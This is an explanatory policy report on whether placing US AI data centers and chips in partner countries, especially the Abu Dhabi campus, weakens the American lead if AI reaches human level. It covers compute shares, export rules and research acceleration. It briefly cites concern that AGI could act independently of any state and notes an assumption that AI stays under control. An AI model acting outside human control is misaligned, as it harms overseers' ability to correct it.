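# Whether moving AI capability to partner countries would weaken a national lead if AI reaches human level

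## What counts as AI capability, and where it is now

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2025 its government has let companies build very large AI data centers in partner countries, especially in the Persian Gulf. The largest planned site is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Researchers and officials disagree about whether such projects give away the US lead or the lead depends on them. That lead could prove decisive if AI reaches human level, meaning that it can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

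At five gigawatts, the full UAE–US AI campus would draw roughly seventeen times as much power as xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer of March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus needed about 300 megawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as leader of the consortium behind the campus, with American partners. Most of the campus is still only planned. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two buildings totaling 200 megawatts were complete. The UAE has been revising the rest of the plan since the Iran war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

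Data centers like these supply compute, the processing power of specialized AI chips that developers use to build and run AI models. Developers build a model by training it. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model, called its weights. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the money or people it took to build it.

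Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference works better near its users, because distance adds delay, while training can be done almost anywhere that has power. But developers also use inference in the research that leads to new frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, so a data center that never trains a model can still contribute to the next frontier model. No one has good long-run figures on how compute is divided between training and inference. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference would need more energy than training from 2027, and a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

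### What can go abroad

Offshoring, in this debate, means placing chips, data centers, models or AI work in another country, whether a domestic or a foreign company owns them. The word covers at least five things that can move separately:

- the site, which is the land, the building and the power connection in the host country;
- ownership of the chips, which carries the right to sell them, move them or choose who rents them;
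- operation of the data center, which means running the machines day to day and controlling who gets onto them;
- the model weights;
- know-how, the knowledge of how to design and train models, most of it in engineers' heads and in unpublished software.

Suppose an American company leases a building in Abu Dhabi, fills it with its own chips, sends its own staff to run them, and loads its own model to serve customers nearby. The site is foreign, but the company still owns and operates the chips. A copy of the model's weights is now abroad, where a thief or a government could try to get it, but no one else has the file. The engineers who know how to train the next model may never leave California. If the company instead sold the chips to a local firm and rented them back, ownership would move abroad but little else would change. Weights can also go abroad without any chips being moved, as when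 a developer publishes them.

Even inside the United States, the company that makes a model often doesn't own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Throughout the supply chain, the countries where companies are headquartered also differ from the countries where production takes place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries occupy them. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four.

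### Who has authority over a data center

Several governments can claim authority over the same building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains the two legal principles that matter most. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim authority over what happens on its soil, which gives the UAE a claim in the Abu Dhabi example. Under the nationality principle, a state may claim authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act, which gives the United States a claim because the operator is American. A third government might also have a claim because its citizens' data sit on the servers.

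A government can have a legal claim over data or chips without controlling them. Whether it can obtain the data, or stop a customer from using the chips, depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. The host country tends to start with an advantage. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can write laws that apply to computers abroad, but enforcing them is difficult and other states may contest the attempt.

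Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, but these account for 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment rises to 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5 percent of all investment in the dataset, which includes sites in China, where public information is limited. The 48 percent is only a rough measure of computing power because it is based on investment. Projects with no identifiable operator make up 36 percent of the value, and the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, months before the Gulf agreements. Even so, a great deal of the compute on foreign soil is within reach of American law, at least on paper.

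### Where the compute is

The most quoted figure is that the United States has three quarters of the world's AI compute. It comes from Pilz and colleagues, who counted AI supercomputers, which they defined as single-campus systems of AI chips with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system of their day. In March 2025 the United States accounted for about 75 percent of the performance in their data and China for 15 percent. Epoch AI gave the same shares for May 2025. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union below 5 percent in 2025 and judged that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together hold less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. The Gulf started with almost no AI compute. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud providers in October 2023, they found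 three cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) in the UAE, none of which offered the AI chips they were looking for.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The earlier figure of 75 percent describes large clusters at a single date, while this one covers several years of chips, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a decline. Epoch AI also counts compute by owner, wherever the chips are located. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter, and Chinese companies held just over 5 percent.

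| What the count measures | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Investment in data centers outside the US, by operator | Third quarter of 2024 | 48% | 5% | Richardson and colleagues |
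| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | October 2023 | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

The last row shows that counting cloud regions can mislead. China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States did, but only nine regions in the world offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Data center counts have the same weakness. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reports 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count is a poor guide to how many AI chips they contain.

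The better counts are also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly right. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The table's 5 percent figure for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips, which is one reason to treat it with caution. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It used two methods, one based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on evidence of their resale inside China, and the results largely overlap. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1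 million H100-equivalents, so the median is about 4 percent of the world's compute and the top of the range is about 9 percent. Adding the high figure would nearly triple the Chinese share in the table but still leave Chinese companies far behind American ones.

That 5 percent also excludes remote access, the use of chips in another country over the internet. If a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia or the Gulf, it can use them, but they don't count toward China's total, whether chips are counted by location or by owner. This is probably the most problematic omission for a debate about offshoring, because such renting could grow in partner countries' data centers.

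A third difficulty is that the standard unit, the H100-equivalent, suits training but understates what China can do with models that already exist. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200, but its memory is so fast that it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

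A country's total AI compute is a poor guide to how much its frontier developers have. Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a newer dataset that estimates how much compute the leading developers use and how they divide it among research, training and inference. How much compute these developers use, and for what, matters more to who reaches human-level AI first than where the average chip is located.

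### Three ways to measure a lead

A national lead is a country's advantage over its rivals. Three common measures are how many months ahead the country's best models are, its share of compute, and its power to deny compute or models to others. In 2026, the American position looked different on each measure.

The American lead in AI models looked small, though the evidence does not allow an estimate much more precise than "some months". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and fell to 6 percent in June. By October, *China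 narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Percentages on a test are hard to convert into months because the last few points can be the slowest to gain, and CAISI compared only publicly released models.

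The US lead in compute was wide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. By Epoch AI's count of chip owners, the lead had also been growing. The Chinese share of the world's AI chips fell over the same years in which Chinese models became serious competitors. More compute evidently does not put a country's models a proportionate number of months ahead, at least not at once.

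The United States can deny rivals AI chips because they cannot easily make their own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. This puts the United States in a strong position, though the smuggling estimates suggest that export rules do not always keep chips from rivals.

Offshoring can raise some of these measures and lower others. If an American company builds a data center in the Gulf instead of Texas, the American share of compute falls when counted by location and stays the same when counted by owner. If the company could not have built in Texas, the share by owner rises. The gap between models need not change. Washington's power to deny access could rise or fall, because it gives up territorial jurisdiction over the chips but gains something it can threaten to withhold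 from the host. People who disagree about whether the campus in Abu Dhabi "weakens" or "extends" the lead may be using different measures.

They may also sincerely disagree. One side holds that chips are too scarce to spare, and that placing them under foreign governments gives up part of an advantage the United States could badly need if AI reaches human level. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), chip production became the binding constraint on new compute in 2026. The other side holds that the United States cannot keep its lead without foreign electricity, capital, markets and allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this case for a coalition of democracies, but the UAE is not a democracy.

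## Why human-level AI would raise the value of a lead

In 2026 a country can be several months behind in AI and still get by, because its companies can use good models from elsewhere. People who fear offshoring think this would change if AI reached human level, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect that chips would then do the work of people, that AI would speed up the development of better AI, and that the leader's armed forces and intelligence agencies would gain capabilities that rivals had no time to counter. The most ambitious version of the argument is that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over rivals economically or militarily, whatever they do.

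### How close AI is to human level

By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, though people still set most of the direction. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without human help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the figures cover only the tasks they chose to hand over, and the mix of those tasks changed between March and October.

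Anthropic introduced a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead. It estimates that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate deserves some caution because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

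AI agents are still weak at judgment and planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work, and OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. In interviews, the researchers credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. On this evidence, AI has not reached human level, but it is quickly getting closer in the kind of work that produces the next model.

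### Chips as workers

OpenAI's researchers already treat compute as a partial substitute for colleagues. In October their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If AI reached human level, an employer who wanted more workers could run more chips.

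At five gigawatts, the campus planned in Abu Dhabi could power about 2.5 million AI chips, if each chip draws about 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment. Estimating how many workers those chips could equal requires assumptions about how many of the chips do this kind of work, how many copies of the model each chip can run, how fast and how long each copy works, and how much of its output is usable. A large model may need several chips, but those chips can run many copies at once, so the number of copies per chip could be well below or well above one.

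| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips doing this work | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Model copies per chip | 0.125 | 2 | 10 |
| Speed compared with a person | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours compared with a 40-hour week | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of output that is usable | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| **Human-equivalent workers on 2.5 million chips** | **about 78,000** | **5 million** | **128 million** |

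These assumptions are illustrative, because no human-level model exists to measure them on. The estimated number of AI workers ranges from the population of a small city to most of the American workforce. The number of copies per chip alone changes the estimate by a factor of 80, so a more efficient model could add far more workers than a second campus would. Under the middle assumptions, the 200 megawatts already complete in Abu Dhabi would support about 200,000 workers.

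Even five million AI workers would raise a large economy's output by only a few percent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models competition between two economies after AGI. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so a country's effective workforce is its people plus its AI workers, adjusted for productivity. Output depends on this workforce and on capital such as factories and buildings. If capital's share of output is one third, a common assumption in economics, output rises with the workforce to the power of two thirds. The United States has about 170 million workers. If other capital stayed the same, adding five million workers of average productivity would increase the workforce by 3 percent and output by about 2 percent. Adding 128 million would raise output by about 45 percent.

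A 2 percent larger economy would not let a country prevail over its rivals. But five million capable workers would transform AI development if the work could be divided among them, because the leading developers employ only thousands of people. The same is true of searching for flaws in computer systems. Whoever controlled the chips and had the weights would choose what work to give them. Deciding where to build a campus would therefore also mean deciding which governments could gain access to a workforce of that size.

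### AI that speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

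The estimate is for benchmark scores on well-specified tasks and may not carry over to work with less clear goals. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

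Other evidence also points to acceleration, though the cause is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That was a new technique that people could have found without much help from AI. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He worked from the fact that the company's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

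If AI doubles the pace of research, a head start of eight months covers ground that used to take sixteen. But a follower with good AI also speeds up, and it can copy. A simple model shows when the gap would grow. Let G be the gap between leader and follower, measured in months of progress at the old pace. Each month, G changes by

a + (f − c) × G

where

- a is the extra progress the leader makes each month because it has more compute and more researchers;
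- f is the feedback, the extra monthly progress that each month of better AI brings;
- c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by reading published work, hiring people, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) or theft.

If c is larger than f, the gap settles at a/(c − f). If f is larger, the gap grows by more each month. The table sets a at 0.4 and starts with a gap of eight months, roughly what the US government's testers found in April 2026.

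| Feedback (f) | Copying (c) | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 8 months | 8 months | stays at 8 |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 4 months | 3 months | settles at 3 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 11 months | 13 months | settles at 20 |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 19 months | 36 months | grows without limit |
| 0.12 | 0.16 | 9 months | 9 months | settles at 10 |

METR's figures allow a rough guess at f. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about 23 months of progress in a year. AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in pace, or about 0.7. Dividing 0.7 by 23 gives an f of about 0.03. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and nobody has a good measurement of c. Still, the values in the first row fit the situation in 2026, when the United States had a very wide lead in compute but a lead of only some months in models.

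Stronger feedback makes leaks more damaging. With f at 0.03, doubling the rate of copying shortens the lead after two years by five months. With f at 0.12, it shortens the lead by 27 months. Extra compute also becomes more valuable. Doubling a adds about six months to the lead after two years when feedback is weak and about sixteen when it is strong. So as AI approached human level, a campus in a partner country would help the lead more if it added compute that American developers could not get otherwise, and would harm it more if it leaked. Both sides can accept this model and still disagree about which effect is larger.

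In reality, f would not stay constant. It could rise as agents take over the planning that people still do, or fall as the easier improvements run out. More AI researchers also need more chips for their experiments, so doubling the workforce overnight would not double the results.

Sytsma's much richer model tracks gaps in technology, in deployment (how widely an economy uses AI), in hardware and sometimes in capital. Sytsma ran it thousands of times with widely varying assumptions and found two broad outcomes. In one, copying and slow investment erode the lead. In the other, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, even a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

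In the model, self-improving AI is sufficient to produce this outcome but not necessary. A country that deploys AI widely can use what it learns to improve its models, and it can spend the profits on more hardware. Together, these two feedback loops can widen the gap even if each is too weak to do so alone. They are easier to interrupt than self-improving AI, especially early on. Sytsma assumes throughout that AI works reliably and stays under control, which developers have not yet achieved with current models.

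### The case for a decisive advantage

The military argument requires fewer AI workers than it would take to fill an economy. In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, described to a Senate subcommittee a hypothetical case in which an AI company announces that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Under the middle assumptions above, this would take half a million chips and one gigawatt of power, a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity.

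*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025) names two ways AGI could change the balance between states. The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defenses that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike". The second is a slower shift in the basis of military competition as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. This shift could, for instance, favor forces that find targets over forces that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. The paper's other three problems are that AGI could teach non-experts to build dangerous weapons, that it could act independently of any state, and that the race to build it could itself cause a conflict. Mitre told the senators only that AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage, and advised them to prepare for several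 outcomes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI companies to automate the work of their own researchers by about 2027 or 2028. They could then run millions of copies of these automated researchers, make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and take AI far beyond human level. Such AI would also speed up other research, including weapons research. Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition whose technology was perhaps two decades ahead defeated Iraq's army with few losses of its own. If AI could compress decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two, or possibly months, could allow an equally one-sided victory. He thought the leading country might even be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example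 by locating its rival's submarines.

This is why Aschenbrenner wanted the largest training clusters in the United States or closely allied democracies. He singled out the Gulf monarchies as a danger. A host government would have physical access to the machines holding the weights. It could seize the compute once AI became powerful enough, and until then it could use the threat as leverage. Aschenbrenner compared this to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. He also rejected the claim that developers had to go abroad for electricity, arguing that the United States had ample natural gas but that its permitting rules and climate commitments hindered its use.

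Events since 2024 support part of this forecast. AI companies are automating research, and METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on closer to ten years of progress in one. A doubling is consistent with a speed-up that will reach tenfold and with one that is about to level off.

Belief in a decisive advantage also has effects, whether or not it is correct. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government during an AI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have cut short the government's normal procedures. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper on the United States and China, cooperation would bring both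 countries the most growth, but each has reason to sabotage the other. The possibility of wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes this worse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also warn against an all-out race and recommend making the country more resilient instead. A lead that provokes an attack before it brings any benefit is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed. His plan has this problem as much as any other, because a cluster in Pennsylvania would also provoke a rival.

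### Whether a lead of months would be enough

Many people doubt that any country could keep such a lead long enough to use it. Chinese developers have repeatedly produced models comparable to American ones within months, with a small fraction of the compute. In the simple model, this suggests that c is high. AI companies evidently think it could be even higher, since Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other developers.

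For this objection to hold once AI reaches human level, followers would have to keep catching up even as the leader sped up. They might have less to copy by then if companies kept their best models for internal use. Those who expect a decisive advantage would have to show that the gap widens with each generation of models. Estimates of the gap in 2026 conflict and don't favor either side.

Even a widening gap would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into a lasting result. The United States would need to use its advantage within the months available, and its government would have to be willing to do so. Sytsma similarly distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to dominate. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but never used it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

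Physical bottlenecks are the next difficulty. A million AI engineers can design a better drone in a week, but someone has to build the factory, obtain the materials and test the result. The calculation for the American economy includes a mild version of this problem. In the high case, the workforce grew by 75 percent but output rose by only 45 percent, because the number of factories and machines stayed the same. Chips are also a bottleneck for AI research, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

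Bottlenecks also slow followers, sometimes more than the leader. Sytsma finds that scarce hardware limits the leader's use of AI at first, but can later protect its position if the leader's profits pay for new capacity faster than rivals can invest. China's chip shortage fits this pattern. A country with few chips can run few AI workers, even if it has a copy of the best model. The objection therefore weakens the case for a sudden military victory, but it also gives more reason to count chips carefully before sending them abroad.

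Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need almost no physical production. This makes Mitre's first strike the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive. Its supporters would have to show that an attack could disable military systems, many of which are cut off from the internet, and keep them disabled. They would also have to explain why such an attack would deter or defeat a country with nuclear weapons. Skeptics would have to show that defenders with slightly older AI could find and repair flaws about as fast as attackers could exploit them.

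Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first has ever mattered as much as those racing to build AI assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that rose during past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economies over decades. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and brought machine tools into one industry after another. Japan led in important branches of electronics in the 1980s, and some Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but its challenge faded as it fell behind the United States in using computers across the economy.

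An OpenAI paper on international security similarly concludes from history that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If this holds for AI, a few months' lead in frontier models is a poor measure of national power, and the number of companies, hospitals and government offices that use AI well would be a better one.

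Human-level AI could break this pattern, however. In Ding's cases, countries adopted a technology slowly mainly because they had too few people with the skills to apply it. Human-level AI would supply those skills itself. It could redesign software and train staff in thousands of firms at once. Anyone defending the historical argument would have to show that other things also slow adoption, such as regulation, old equipment, or managers who don't want to reorganize. AI would not remove all of these obstacles. Those who expect a break with history would have to show AI spreading through ordinary businesses in years rather than decades, with a clear effect on productivity.

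Offshoring could still do harm under Ding's theory, but the harm would be different. If chips are scarce and power comes from wide use of AI, filling a data center in Abu Dhabi may do harm by making American firms wait longer for compute.

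## What the United States has allowed its partners to have

Exporting the most advanced American AI chips to Abu Dhabi requires the US government's permission, so Washington has had to decide how much compute its partners may have. In January 2025 the Biden administration set numerical limits for most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned them four months later and began negotiating with one government at a time. Its July 2026 rule for the UAE names the organizations that may receive chips without a license and does not limit the number of chips.

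### How a chip export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. Whether an export needs a license depends on the chip's entry on the department's control list, the destination and the buyer. As BIS enforced the rules in 2026, a German company could buy Nvidia's best chips for a data center in Germany without a license, but the German subsidiary of a Chinese company needed one.

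US law also applies to chips that never pass through the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but BIS's rules cover any advanced AI chip that is the direct product of American technology or software.

If a sale needs a license, the exporter applies with details of the chips, the buyer and the expected users. BIS usually consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments, then decides under a published policy for that kind of case. Under a "presumption of approval", the exporter can expect a license unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a "presumption of denial", it can expect a refusal unless they find a reason to approve. "Case-by-case review" presumes neither outcome. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In return, exporters had to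 make several certifications, including one that identified certain customers who would use the chips remotely.

A license covers a stated quantity for a stated buyer and then expires. BIS can attach conditions, such as security measures and regular reports. It can also create a license exception, which lets exporters skip the application if they meet certain conditions. In 2025, sending data center chips like the H100 to the UAE or Saudi Arabia required a license.

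### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, was the fullest attempt to specify how much compute could go abroad. In the preamble, which appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It also expected large economic and social benefits if trustworthy organizations used the models under secure conditions.

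The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could trade chips among themselves with few restrictions. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused chips. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy a limited amount. These included the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

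The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed each capped country licensed chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 through 2027, which is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap and then refuse further ones.

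Companies could get more than these country caps allowed, because the caps covered only ordinary licenses. A data center operator could apply to become a "validated end user", a company that BIS had vetted in advance. Approval for a single country came with a separate allowance that grew over time. A company based in a capped country could get this approval only if that country's government had an arrangement with Washington.

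| What the limit applied to | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders without a license, per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Licensed exports to one capped country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 |
| One vetted company's chips in one country, end of 2025 | 1,583 million TPP | 100,000 |
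| One vetted company's chips in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

The largest American companies could seek a "universal" approval that covered data centers in most of the world. In exchange, they had to keep at least 50 percent of their compute in the United States. They could put no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. The rule did not require American companies without this approval to keep half their compute at home.

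Google, for example, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 4.3 million H100-equivalents. With universal approval, it would have had to keep at least 2.1 million in the United States and could have placed up to 1.1 million in capped countries. Up to 300,000 of those could have gone to the UAE, six times what the whole country could have received under ordinary licenses. If Google had used its full 7 percent in three capped countries, it would have had 4 percent left for all the others.

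Because the limits were shares of a company's total, they tied its growth abroad to its growth at home. Google would have needed about 13 chips elsewhere for every chip in the UAE, so building more in Texas would have allowed it to build more in Abu Dhabi.

The rule would probably have slowed the Abu Dhabi campus rather than prevented it. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute had about 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the rule would have let them place about 840,000 in the UAE. The full campus could power about 2.5 million chips, most of them more powerful than an H100. The five companies would have had to triple their total compute before they could fill it by themselves.

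The rule was stricter about how companies could use the chips. Without special permission, a vetted company could not train a frontier model in a capped country, or rent chips to a customer from a capped country to train such a model. It could run finished models there and make limited adjustments to them. It could store the weights of a closed frontier model there only under strict security and in a building owned or operated by a company from the United States or one of the 18 partners. For example, if a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

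On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The diplomatic complaint had some substance, since 17 of the European Union's 27 members were missing from the list of 18 partners, as were Switzerland and Israel. The claim about innovation is harder to judge because the main requirements never took effect.

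BIS also told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, in a new rule on remote access.

### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, the day compliance would have begun, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 would build it on ten square miles and operate it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the compute was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Both governments promised stricter checks on customers, and the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of chips to unauthorized users.

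The number of chips is known only from news reports. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that the UAE might import more than a million advanced Nvidia chips, with a fifth going to G42. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* puts the limit at 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. If both reports are right, G42 could receive 100,000 chips a year and American companies 400,000. At 2 kilowatts per chip, each year's 500,000 chips would need about one gigawatt, so the campus would take about five years to fill.

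Even if every chip were only as powerful as an H100, one year's supply would be ten times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap on licensed exports to the UAE. G42's share departs less from the rule. As a vetted company, G42 could have had up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE by 2027, slightly more than it would get from three years of its reported allocation if the chips were all H100s. If they were newer chips, three years' allocation would be well above that limit.

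In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. According to the White House, the UAE committed to build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that in July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

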